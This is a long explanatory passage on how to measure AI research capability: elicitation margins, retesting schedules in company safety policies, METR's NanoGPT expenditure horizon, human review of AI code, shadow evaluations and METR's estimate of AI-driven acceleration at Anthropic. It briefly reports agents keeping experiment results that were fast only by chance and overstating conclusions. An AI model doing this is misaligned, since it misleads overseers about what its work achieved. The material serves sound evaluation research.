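Direct measurements from 2025 and 2026 suggest that a good model gains little from a more elaborate scaffold. METR uses its own general-purpose scaffolds, which could understate what models can do with the coding agents their developers build for them. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares METR's scaffolds with those agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. When METR repeatedly resampled its data, Claude Opus 4.5 had a longer time horizon with Claude Code in 50.7 per cent of the samples, so neither scaffold had a clear advantage. GPT-5 did better with Codex in only 14.5 per cent. The companies' scaffolds were at some disadvantage because they mostly serve users who check in on the work, and GPT-5 sometimes ended a run by offering further help when there was no user to reply.

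Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, tested the same idea on machine-learning work. Their agents built models for up to 30 tasks from MLE-bench, which compares each result with a leaderboard of human entries. In the main comparisons, every agent had 24 hours and one graphics processor. The researchers began with a model that had to write a whole program without running it. Giving it a coding environment where it could read files, run code and fix errors produced by far the largest improvement they measured.

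Further additions to the agent did little to improve results. In a 14-task comparison, a single agent working alone beat 66.5 per cent of human entries on average. It beat 63.6 per cent when it could delegate to assistants. Three agents running side by side beat 67.8 per cent, but only 58.9 per cent when they could also send each other messages. The single agent also matched or beat four published research scaffolds with every frontier model in the study. The only scaffold to average higher did so with Gemma 4 31B, a smaller model, and the difference was within the margin of error.

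*ResearchGym* (2026) found much the same on AI research tasks, where changing the scaffold left overall performance and the main bottlenecks similar. But Gundlach, Brown and colleagues concluded from results on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public index of agents, that the choice of scaffold can matter nearly as much as the choice of model. These findings are compatible if most of the benefit comes from the step Brilliantov and colleagues identified. A tester who gave a strong model a working coding environment probably needs only a small allowance for better scaffolds, while one who tested it in a chat window needs a large one.

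Extra computation can matter much more. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured time horizons on cybersecurity tasks at an 80 per cent success rate. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the horizon at the frontier from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. The 14-hour figure is partly extrapolated, because the longest task takes a person 12 hours. But one recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours, which is well within the range of the tasks.

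AISI explains that the number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take on the same task. An agent uses thousands of tokens on a one-minute task and millions on a one-hour task, so a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first. On a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, no model succeeded with a budget below 30 million tokens. AISI also notes that token prices are falling, so a budget that only a well-funded tester can afford today may be routine in a year.

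METR, however, saw almost no change when it raised the budget for Opus 4.5 with Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million tokens. Its starting budget was more than three times as large as AISI's, and its agents could not find out whether an answer was right before submitting it as final. The cybersecurity agents could, and AISI expects extra computation to help most where agents can check their own work. Agents can do this in much of machine-learning engineering, but not when choosing a good research question. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), a larger budget would not have helped much, because neither agent used all the computation it had and expert reviewers objected mainly to the agents' choice of experiments and their judgement.

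### A formula for the margin

Let L be the measured level of ability, E the factor by which further elicitation could raise it, and G the factor by which ability could grow before the next test. If T is the capability threshold, the margin is large enough when

L × E × G < T

Suppose, for illustration, that a model has a measured time horizon of 12 hours, that better elicitation would double it, and that the company expects one more doubling before the next test. The horizon could then reach 12 × 2 × 2 = 48 hours, so the threshold has to be higher than that. If the threshold is 40 hours, the company should strengthen its safeguards now, even though the measured horizon is less than a third of the threshold.

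The same formula shows how long the company can wait before testing again. If ability doubles every d months, then G after t months is 2^(t/d), and the inequality becomes

t < d × log₂(T / (L × E))

For the same model, with a threshold of 100 hours and a doubling time of four months, the company could wait about eight months. If better elicitation could quadruple the horizon instead of doubling it, the wait would be about four months, because each doubling of E shortens the wait by one doubling time.

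To estimate E, the tester can improve the set-up in stages and record how much each change adds. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes how the institute standardised this work. Under its checklist, researchers set a baseline, run a pilot study, keep test data from leaking into training, repair egregious failures, and try all the prompting techniques that might help. They report which techniques worked and which failed, so that colleagues don't repeat the failures. AISI also considers how much skill and computing power different kinds of attacker would have. For research ability, the equivalent question is what the company's own engineers could do, which suggests a large E unless they helped with the test.

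AISI suggests that elicitation can also help with forecasting, because what a model does today with a lot of help may show what later models will do with little. One example that fits comes from a forecasting paper cited by Jason Starace, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33 per cent of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, with light elicitation and 62.2 per cent with heavy elicitation. *Harness Engineering* (2026) cites a result of about 74 per cent for a later frontier model in a deliberately minimal scaffold, so heavy elicitation of the earlier model had shown much of the improvement in advance.

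### How often to test again

Early company policies controlled G by limiting how much could change between tests. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, of September 2023, called for new tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that counts better training methods as well as more processors. It also called for tests every three months, to catch progress in fine-tuning and tools. OpenAI's draft Preparedness Framework of the same year called for tests after every twofold increase. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of 2024 aimed for tests at every sixfold increase and after every three months of fine-tuning progress.

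The time limits were needed because enhancements that cost less than 1 per cent as much as a training run would never set off a fourfold trigger. Anthropic lengthened its limit to six months in October 2024. Its 2023 policy also built a margin into the scoring. According to Davidson and colleagues, Anthropic counted a task as passed if the model succeeded one time in ten, and the threshold as reached if the model passed half the tasks.

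Companies have since relied less on fixed multiples. OpenAI's 2025 framework tied its assessments to new or updated systems that could plausibly reach a threshold, and Anthropic's 2026 policy relies on recurring risk reports. Developers have more freedom to test when something important changes, but outsiders have less to check. By contrast, anyone with access to the company's training records could have verified a fourfold rule.

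An explicit forecast can replace a fixed interval. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it measured a time horizon of 2 hours and 42 minutes, then estimated how far OpenAI's models might advance in the following six months. It resampled its data many times to get a range of plausible current horizons and growth rates, and projected each sample forward. It also allowed for the possibility that OpenAI had equally capable models in house before the release. METR took a result near the top of the range as its worst case, which was 13 hours and 25 minutes by April 2026.

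METR thought that most reasonable variants of the method would give a horizon below 20 hours. Twenty hours is about 7 times the measured horizon, and METR judged that even this would fall short of the dangers it was concerned with, which included AI that speeds up AI researchers more than tenfold. METR also avoided an excessive margin by sampling the level and the growth rate together instead of multiplying one worst case by another.

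The projection held up reasonably well, since OpenAI's later GPT-5.6 Sol reached 11.3 hours under METR's standard scoring, below the worst case. But the calculation had no separate factor for elicitation. METR checked other scaffolds and found no improvement. It also accepted, without independent verification, OpenAI's assurance that it had shared any technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically. METR warned that an algorithmic breakthrough or an unusually large increase in computation could break the trend.

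### Old gains, double counting and full marks

Gains measured on old models are an unreliable guide to E. The jump from 5 to 30 per cent in METR's 2024 study came from turning a raw text predictor into an agent, and companies now do most of that work before anyone tests the model, so it would make no sense to multiply a 2026 model's score by six. Old figures may instead understate the gain from extra computation. McFadyen and colleagues compared three generations of models from Anthropic and OpenAI with the same scaffold and budgets, and found that newer models usually scored higher at large budgets, where they solved harder tasks and solved them more consistently. A developer therefore needs new measurements for each generation, with separate figures for scaffolds and for tokens.

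A margin can also count the same improvement twice. Suppose a model has a horizon of 6 hours with a plain scaffold and 12 hours after the testers have tuned the scaffold and raised the token budget. The 12 already includes the doubling from elicitation, so if the company enters 12 for L and 2 for E, it needs separate evidence that its engineers could double the horizon again. The more generous the test, the closer E should be to 1. It may still be above 1, since a company's engineers can have tools and computing power that the testers didn't have.

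Growth raises a similar problem, because G already includes ordinary progress in elicitation. The usual trends in time horizons come from successive models, each with the scaffolds and training methods of its day. A developer who added Lifland and colleagues' yearly gain to G would count that progress twice. But the trend does not correct for a shortfall that all the tests share. If every model in the series scored half what it could have, the growth rate would be right but every level would be too low by half, so the company would still need an E of 2.

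The shortfall sometimes changes from one generation to the next, which makes the growth rate wrong too. For models released over the past year, AISI found that the cybersecurity trend was about 60 per cent steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A company that took both L and G from the smaller budget would schedule its next test too late.

This arithmetic fails once a model can do nearly every task in the test. METR estimated the longest horizon its task set could measure by constructing a composite agent whose score on each task was the best that any real agent had achieved. The composite's horizon was about 10 hours, or 15 hours and 35 minutes when METR excluded some tasks it suspected were faulty. The worst case METR had projected for the next six months, 13 hours and 25 minutes, was already close to the limit of what its test could measure.

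AISI has met the same limit in cybersecurity. It reports that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on its longest narrow tasks, even when capped at 2.5 million tokens. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reports that AISI keeps the cap partly because success rates without it are too high to calculate a horizon. The cap gives AISI a number it can compare across models, but it withholds the computation that a generous test is supposed to supply.

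A result of "at least 12 hours" can show that a model has crossed a safety threshold, but not that it is safely below one, because the result has no upper limit. Multiplying it by the factors from the earlier example gives "at least 48 hours", which has no upper limit either. The developer then has to write longer tasks, find other evidence of what the model can't do, or apply the stronger safeguards.

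## The case for realistic settings

A generous test with a wide safety margin can stop a company from overlooking a dangerous model, but it gives little idea of how much the model would speed up the company's research. The danger comes from that speed-up, and an agent contributes to it only if it can do useful work under the conditions inside the company.

Suppose an agent at an AI company makes a small training script 5 per cent faster after 2,000 submissions to an exact scorer. The company benefits if the change also helps its much larger models, its engineers can add it to their code without breaking anything, and the 2,000 training runs cost less than a researcher would have spent on the same gain. If any of these conditions fails, the agent has shown a real ability but has not helped with the company's next model.

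Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that most benchmarks use well-defined, self-contained tasks with results that are easy to check. In real work, one task depends on another, goals change, and people may disagree about whether the result is any good. METR similarly thinks agents may solve many "toy" research problems well without being able to improve algorithms that experts have already optimised heavily.

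On this view, a tester who wants to learn about progress should give the agent a budget a company would pay and code from real projects. The judge should apply the standards of whoever would use the result.

### The expenditure horizon

METR's 2026 study of the NanoGPT speedrun is the clearest example of a test that gives agents and humans the same budget. It introduces the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which an agent and a human achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value only below that amount. In principle, the budget covers wages, tokens and the processors that run the experiments.

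Let a(x) be the agent's improvement, in per cent, after it has spent x dollars. If a person needs c dollars for each 1 per cent, the human improvement is x/c, and the horizon is the amount x* above zero at which the two curves cross:

a(x*) = x* / c

The curves cross only if the agent starts ahead and its returns then diminish faster than the human's. METR thinks this describes current agents, which tend to beat people on small budgets and lose to them on large ones. An agent that stayed ahead at every budget would have no horizon. Staying ahead at every budget across frontier AI research would meet many companies' definitions of automated research.

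A hypothetical agent gains 0.64 per cent from its first $800 and has to spend four times as much to double that gain. Humans spend $2,500 for each 1 per cent gained.

| Money spent | Agent's gain | Human's gain |
|---|---|---|
| $800 | 0.64% | 0.32% |
| $3,200 | 1.28% | 1.28% |
| $7,200 | 1.92% | 2.88% |

The horizon is $3,200, but a sensible company would switch from the agent to a person at $800, when another dollar spent on either buys the same improvement. By $3,200, another dollar spent on the agent buys only half as much improvement as a dollar of human labour. The agent's 0.64 per cent improvement at $800 would have cost $1,600 in human labour, so the company has saved $800. METR calls this amount the cost saving and considers it a somewhat better measure of economic value than the horizon, though harder to explain and to estimate.

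### What the NanoGPT runs found

To estimate the cost of human work on the speedrun, METR interviewed two prolific contributors, who remembered spending about 142 hours on six records that together saved 9.8 per cent, or roughly 14 hours per 1 per cent. METR also had a language model estimate the effort behind the other records, and raised its figures by 58 per cent because it had underestimated the contributors' hours. This gave about 16 hours per 1 per cent, which METR priced at $150 an hour and rounded to $2,500 per 1 per cent. The rate had hardly changed while the record fell from 3 minutes to about 1.5, so METR drew the human curve as a straight line.

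Six models then tried to improve the March 2026 record, a training time of 85.56 seconds. Each run could last up to five days, use 32 processors and spend up to $10,000. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but the gains disappeared when METR ran their solutions again. Training times vary slightly between identical runs, so an agent that tries many variants and keeps the fastest will sometimes keep one that was fast only by chance. These two models had a horizon of $0, while the other four ranged from $600 to $3,300, with Claude Opus 4.8 the highest.

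METR recalculated the horizons of the two best models with a lower and a higher human cost. The figures in brackets are the agent's gain at the crossing point, calculated by dividing each horizon by the human cost.

| Human cost of 1% | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 (0.12%) | $160 (0.16%) |
| $2,500 | $3,300 (1.3%) | $2,300 (0.9%) |
| $10,000 | $14,400 (1.4%) | $9,400 (0.9%) |

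The horizon in dollars depends heavily on a cost that METR could estimate only roughly. But the gains in the last two rows are almost the same, so these agents found most of the improvements they could early, and spending more would have added little. METR explains that agents can find only certain kinds of improvement. If so, running the same agent again mostly produces improvements it has already found.

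The speedrun's maintainer also reviewed the changes and judged about 70 per cent of the ideas good enough to adopt, but those ideas accounted for only about 60 per cent of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50 per cent of GPT-5.5's. He admired GPT-5.5's redesign of the code that loads the training data. He rejected a change that kept training until the model just reached the target, because it fitted this one target too closely. He called most of the rest "fiddling with knobs", of little use for other models. METR estimated the total human effort on the speedrun at about $250,000 and concluded that agents working alone had so far had minimal effect on it.

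These conditions were still generous in some ways. The agents could score their work as often as they liked, and in most runs 70 to 90 per cent of the money went on experiments. The two human contributors had each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on processors across all their records, and one said the bottleneck was ideas. METR admits that its set-up was probably inefficient but doubts that a cheaper one would have raised the best speedup.

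METR also had to choose between two sources of bias. When it started agents from a November 2024 record, Opus 4.7 mentioned later improvements that it had seen in training. A recent starting point avoids this, but the March 2026 record already included work by AI, which left fewer of the gains that agents can find.

The study's most serious limitation is that it covers only agents working alone. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving at about 1.9 times their earlier rate, largely because staff used AI as an assistant. METR sketches a third curve for people working with agents, but measuring it would take an experiment.

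Redwood Research has questioned whether cost matters separately. It calculates that frontier models complete tasks at their 50 per cent time horizon for roughly 3 per cent of what a person would cost, and that this share has not risen as models improved. This is compatible with METR's result, because an agent can be very cheap on work it can do and still stop finding improvements on a problem that experts have optimised for two years. But Redwood Research's argument concerns the cost of running the model, which was the smaller part of the total cost in most of METR's runs.

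### Automatic scores and human reviewers

In ordinary software work, a program that passes its tests still has to satisfy the people who maintain the code. METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared the two standards on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the maintainers' own tests 38 per cent of the time. METR's staff then examined 15 of its submissions by hand, including four that had passed, and found none that a project could have adopted without changes. The four that had passed all lacked adequate tests of their own, and three of them had poor or missing documentation.

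METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair the submissions that had passed the automatic tests. The original maintainers had taken 1.3 hours on average to do the tasks from scratch, so the agent may have saved a good deal of work even when a reviewer rejected its submission. A pass-or-fail review can therefore understate an agent's usefulness, although automatic scores can overstate it. METR cautioned against taking the absolute numbers too seriously, and its staff would not have had to maintain the code themselves.

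METR (2026) recruited four active maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 code changes written by five AI models. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each change. To measure how strict they were, METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68 per cent of these, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. A model with 34 per cent of its changes accepted would get an adjusted score of 50 per cent.

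Even after this correction, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the automatic tests. On average, the models' acceptance rates were 24 percentage points below their automatic scores. Some changes were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke unrelated code or failed to solve the problem.

The maintainers' standards were realistic, but the agents had only one attempt, whereas a human developer normally gets comments and revises the work. METR says that better prompting or a round of feedback could fix many of the faults, and it does not claim to have found a fundamental limit. The result is good evidence that a benchmark score should not be read as the share of real problems an agent can solve, but it is much weaker evidence about what an engineer could get from the same model in an afternoon.

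### Research questions without a scorer

Much research cannot be scored with a test suite or a timer. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, a team led from Princeton University devised a method it calls shadow evaluation. The team gave an agent the central question of an unpublished paper submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The paper's authors then reviewed the agent's work as they would any conference submission. The agent could not look up the findings, and the reviewers had already spent months on the question.

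The team did this with two papers. One was about whether changes to a language model's weights can control its personality traits separately. The other was about building an alarm that goes off when a model for tabular data becomes less accurate on new data. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each, with $3,000 for its own reasoning, additional credit for processors, and full web access.

The agents did all the engineering. They repaired rented machines that kept crashing, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question beforehand had expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors. But the reviewers scored the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. In the study of data tables, the agent tried a few warning signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could, which the paper's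 reviewer called "a huge leap".

Both agents began with sensible hypotheses, close to the human authors' early ideas, but dropped them after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. A second AI reviewed each draft and never recommended acceptance. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims in response, but neither started again with a new approach. When the team repeated one study with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own scaffold, most of the failures recurred. That agent also spent its whole $3,000 budget in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left.

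Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. The team also discloses that some of its core members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. Still, bias alone is unlikely to explain the rejections, because the AI reviewers had found many of the same flaws.

The lack of supervision may matter more. A researcher at an AI company would probably look at the results after a day and send the agent back to an idea it had abandoned too early. A short conversation with an expert might correct the agents' failures of judgement, so the study may understate what they could contribute as assistants.

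The team also acknowledges that it is unclear how much AI progress depends on open-ended questions. If frontier models improve mainly through many small gains on measurable quantities, real research includes an exact scorer, and removing it makes a test less realistic. METR expects that some frontier work is cheap to check, such as making a finished model run more efficiently. But the value of a pretraining method may become clear only after millions of dollars of computation. A tester therefore needs to know how much of a company's research can be reliably scored. Benchmark progress doesn't settle this, because the index behind METR's figure for Anthropic covers easily verified tasks and, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports, could exaggerate the real improvement.

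### Which company, and when

A setting is realistic only for a particular company, date and use. The projects in METR's code reviews have many contributors and strict rules on documentation. A researcher who will run a script once and delete it can ignore most of those rules, so the same submission could be useless to one team and adequate for another.

Results also depend on which people the models are compared with. *Two red-team critiques of METR's research on long tasks* describes a small experiment in which METR gave models problems from one of its own code repositories. The models did about as well as their time horizons predicted, but only when task length was based on how long outside contractors took, which was 5 to 18 times as long as the code's regular maintainers. At those ratios, a task that takes a contractor one hour takes a maintainer 3 to 12 minutes. A company that replaced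 its own experienced staff with agents would therefore gain much less than the one-hour figure suggests.

Even a company's own tests can give AI agents far fewer resources than they could have in real use there. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes 153 runs of a NanoGPT contest, each using eight processors for up to eight days. It contrasts them with Anthropic's internal test, which optimises a model on a machine without graphics processors, and with an OpenAI test that used one graphics processor for less than a day. Outside testers may also lack access to the right model. The shadow evaluation could not include Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model, because the company had deliberately limited the model's abilities in frontier AI research.

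Realistic tests also go out of date. METR (2026) had to redesign its study of developer productivity partly because many developers now run several agents at once, which makes the time spent on each task hard to interpret. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* pointed out that the NanoGPT study had not tested Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5.

Results from generous and realistic tests age differently, though the usual reply is that every measurement has a date and testers can repeat it. A model that succeeded in a generous test last year can still do at least as well under the same conditions, but an estimate of how useful it was in last year's working practice may no longer apply to anyone.

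### Practice that has not started yet

Even an up-to-date test can miss gains that would come from working differently. The forum post *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that much of the improvement in AI's practical abilities between April and December 2025 came from Claude Code and Codex rather than from better models. If so, a tester who copied April's working methods would have missed much of what a model could do by December.

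The post is an opinion, and METR's comparison found no clear advantage for either product over METR's scaffolds. Both could be right, because METR's agents worked alone, and these products may have helped mainly by making it easier for people to direct and check an agent's work.

Sometimes the only change in practice is that a company decides to spend more. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that the company let two agents work for two weeks on a version of the speedrun that counts training steps instead of time. The agents made about 10,000 runs and used about 14,000 processor-hours. The better agent reached the target in 2,930 steps, against a human record of 2,990. At an assumed price of $2 per processor-hour, this 2 per cent gain would have cost $28,000. That looks like poor value next to METR's estimate of human costs, although the two contests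 are not directly comparable. But Prime Intellect used processors that would otherwise have stood idle. For a company with spare capacity, a project that fails a test based on market prices may be well worth running.

A defender of realism can answer that the stated use can be one the company expects in the future. The tester could ask the company's engineers how they expect to work in six months, and give the agent the processors, internal records and human attention they plan to provide. She could also repeat the test with a larger budget and a round of feedback to see which condition is limiting the agent. These steps account for changes the company can foresee, but not for methods nobody has thought of, so a low score in a realistic test is still a poor reason to rule out danger.

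### The cost of repeating a realistic test

Realistic tests are expensive and take a lot of people's time. Lee notes that METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so one person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and many candidates would have to leave their jobs to take part. METR's six NanoGPT runs, at up to $10,000 each, could have cost $60,000 before anyone reviewed the results. Shadow evaluations need experts who have just finished a suitable paper and can spend days on a review.

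Small samples make the results fragile. Lee quotes METR's Joel Becker as saying that adding or removing a single task could have moved Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon from about 14.5 hours to something like eight or 20. METR's continuous scores help a little, because the size of an improvement carries more information than a pass or a fail, so testers need fewer runs to tell two models apart.

Testers can save effort by running a few realistic tests and using them to correct the results of many simple ones. If maintainers accept about half of the changes that pass automatic tests, a tester can halve the automatic score of a similar model on similar work. But testers must remeasure the correction as models change. In METR's study, acceptance by maintainers seemed to rise about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than automatic scores, which would widen the gap. The evidence for this trend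 was weak, though, and the difference was not statistically significant when METR included only the leading models.

AI reviewers could eventually replace some of the experts. In the shadow evaluations, they repeatedly and correctly rejected drafts, and they cost far less than the human reviewers. But every draft they saw was poor, so the team could not tell whether the AI reviewers would have recognised a good one.

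## What internal use shows about research capability

An AI company can test a new model under real research conditions, rather than imitated ones, by giving it to its staff and seeing whether they make faster progress. Anthropic tracks the effect of its models this way, and in the second half of 2026 it let METR examine the data. METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Staff polled in October estimated individual productivity at about 12 times what it would have been without AI. The estimates differ so much partly because AI speeds up only some of the work that goes into a new model, and partly because people are poor judges of how much AI helps them.

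### A company's conditions beside a test's

| Condition | Typical outside test | Inside the company |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Already released | Often unreleased |
| Agents | One or a few, on a capped budget | As many as the company will pay for |
| Code and data | Public, or written for the test | The company's own code and records of past experiments |
| Human help | None | Experts who set the task and step in |
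| Processors for experiments | Reserved for the run | Shared with other projects |
| Finished work | Scored by a program | Reviewed by colleagues |
| Goal | Fixed and in writing | Often vague, and may change |

The first four rows favour the company. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic had three unreleased models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October 2026. An outsider testing the best public model that autumn was therefore using a weaker model than Anthropic's staff were. The gap in computing power may be larger still. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's loose guess that AI companies run their models with about 10,000 times as much computation as the public can.

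With that much computation, a company can run thousands of agents at once, but their output won't grow in proportion. In METR's NanoGPT study, running the same agent again mostly produced improvements it had already found. Expert staff may help more than extra copies do, and the agents in the Princeton team's shadow evaluations had to work without such staff.

In the last three rows, the work is often easier in a test than inside a company. An agent in a test can use all its processors for experiments it chooses, but at a company the same experiments may delay a colleague's work. Someone at the company also has to review what the agents write. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, points out that if AI speeds up coding enough, researchers may no longer have time to read any of the code. An engineer who asks for "better long-context performance" has not given the agent a scorer or told it which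 other abilities it may sacrifice.

An agent can do better or worse at a company than in a test, depending on the work. It may do better in the test when tuning a small program with an exact score, but it may be able to change the company's training code only if it has access to that code.

### METR's investigation at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence from inside a company is in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and published the assessment on 5 November. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but it used free tokens from Anthropic, mostly to analyse data.

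METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal surveys, and data on training computation, algorithmic efficiency, headcount, code output and spending on agents. It also read internal documents about research contributions that AI had made on its own. Its staff held about 15 interviews, within an agreed scope that excluded particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld information. Two Anthropic researchers who specialised in measuring this acceleration collected data, did analysis and gave feedback. METR could hardly have understood the data without their help, but this meant that the company under study helped interpret the data.

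METR's main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. METR compared how fast Anthropic's models had climbed this index before and after October 2025:

acceleration = points gained per year since October 2025 / points gained per year before

METR estimated that the progress of Anthropic's models had accelerated by a factor of 1.9, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, models that had been gaining 10 points a year would now gain 19.

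METR's estimate depends a good deal on the method. Bot Mutiny reports that it ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable choices of analysis, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that this last estimate might be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

Estimates of acceleration also depend on whether unreleased models are included. Infobae reports that Anthropic's document on Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, gave an acceleration of 1.7, and that METR's figure was higher because it included newer models. According to thezvi, someone who looked only at public models could still argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, without a lasting change of pace.

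The index has its own weaknesses. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of what Anthropic published about the index with Mythos Preview, notes that most benchmarks were too easy for that model, which made its score less certain. The score also depended on which benchmarks were used, and few evaluations linked Anthropic's internal results to public ones. If that link is slightly inaccurate, every internal model will seem too strong or too weak relative to public ones.

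METR combined the index with its other evidence and judged that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. It would not have been surprised if the true rate was closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one. Most of the METR staff on the project held this view, though they still had disagreements and were less sure about broader tasks that are harder to specify. A large acceleration was also surprising because each further improvement tends to take more work than the last. METR expected that Anthropic could speed up only if some other input to its research had grown remarkably.

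### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration in October 2026, and called this number very uncertain. If the pace has risen from 1 to 1.9, that share means AI alone has raised it to about 1.7 (1 + 0.8 × 0.9).

METR reached this view partly by ruling out other explanations. It was confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic was using more computation every year, but growth at the same rate as before would not explain faster progress. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, explains that a burst of hiring, a store of new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain how long it lasted. METR thinks that such causes probably played a large part in late 2025, and that AI became the main cause later.

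This reasoning attributes to AI whatever the other causes don't explain, so it is only as good as the list of other causes. METR also had some direct evidence. In interviews, Anthropic's staff described large gains from AI, mostly from using it as an assistant, and gave some signs that AI working on its own would soon matter more. Anthropic redacted most of the rest of the argument.

METR gave reasons its overall estimate could be too low or too high. It might be too low because some growth rates had risen again recently, because automating more research tasks could speed up progress further, and because the AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects. It might be too high because METR had given too little weight to causes other than AI, or because the AECI concentrates on tasks with checkable answers. Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been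 unusually slow, in which case part of the apparent acceleration is a recovery from that slow period.

That last possibility is hard to rule out with data from one company, because a slow start and a real acceleration produce the same bend in the curve. The estimate of 1.4 from all developers' models is some reason to take the possibility seriously.

### Why uplift exceeds acceleration

Suppose a research project takes ten weeks. The researcher spends five of them writing code and five choosing ideas, waiting for experiments and interpreting results. If AI makes her coding ten times as fast, the coding takes half a week. The project now takes 5.5 weeks, so she finishes it about 1.8 times as fast as before.

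In general, if AI makes a share p of the work s times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, then

overall speed = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

When p is one half, the researcher's work overall can become at most twice as fast, even if coding takes no time. If she correctly reports that AI has made her coding ten times as fast, a reader who assumes the same of her research as a whole would overestimate the speedup by a factor of more than five.

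Her company gains less again, because progress also depends on processors, and AI doesn't give it more of them. Kwa cites a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research:

research speed = (labour speed)^0.55 × (compute)^0.45

Holding compute at 1 isolates the effect of AI. If researchers work 1.8 times as fast, the company's research speed rises by a factor of 1.8^0.55, or about 1.4. Doubling research speed through labour alone would require researchers to work about 3.5 times as fast. The exponents are guesses, but any formula in which compute matters will reduce the gain from faster researchers in a similar way.

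### What staff believe

The staff figure of 12 comes from informal Slack polls in which employees estimated how much the most capable internal model had raised their productivity. The Indian Express reports that the average was double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because employees answered with little effort and estimated their own gains rather than the whole company's. Taken literally, a twelvefold gain in labour would raise the company's research speed almost fourfold under Greenblatt's formula, about twice what METR found.

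Careful surveys have problems as well. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR objected to the sample size of the company's survey of model use and to the coarseness and framing of its questions. METR added that its own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

The best-known evidence for this is a trial METR ran in 2025. IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか？* describes how 16 experienced developers listed real tasks from large open-source projects they had worked on for years. METR randomly allowed or barred AI on each task. When AI was allowed, the developers could use any tool they liked, and most chose the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

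The tasks took the developers 19 per cent longer with AI. They had expected AI to make them 24 per cent faster, and afterwards they believed it had made them 20 per cent faster.

One participant, Quentin Anthony, compared the model to a button that might solve the whole problem, and said that pressing it repeatedly was more fun than the hard alternative. Nate Rush, who worked on the trial, said that the trial had not explained the gap between what participants believed and what it found, and that it measured only time, which is one part of productivity.

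The slowdown itself is weak evidence about Anthropic in late 2026, because the models are far better and Kwa thinks part of the effect came from inexperience with AI, which Anthropic's staff do not share. The trial still matters because the developers were wrong about whether AI had helped, even on tasks they had just done themselves.

According to Kwa, METR later found that it could no longer repeat the randomised trial, because developers gained so much from AI and so strongly preferred to use it. He adds that in a METR survey of a wide range of engineers and researchers, people estimated their own uplift at around twofold. As the tools improved, METR therefore lost the best method for checking such estimates and had to rely on them more.

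If people report a gain of 12 when the true gain is 2, the more likely cause is that they count work they would never have done by hand, since an error like the one in the trial would not produce so large a gap. Kwa gives examples from METR, such as a web page that displays the dependencies between a project's tasks, or a complete rerun of a project's statistics with another method to check one result. Someone who does such a job in an hour reports an enormous gain because it might have taken a week without AI, even though nobody would have spent a week on it.

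### Eight times as much code

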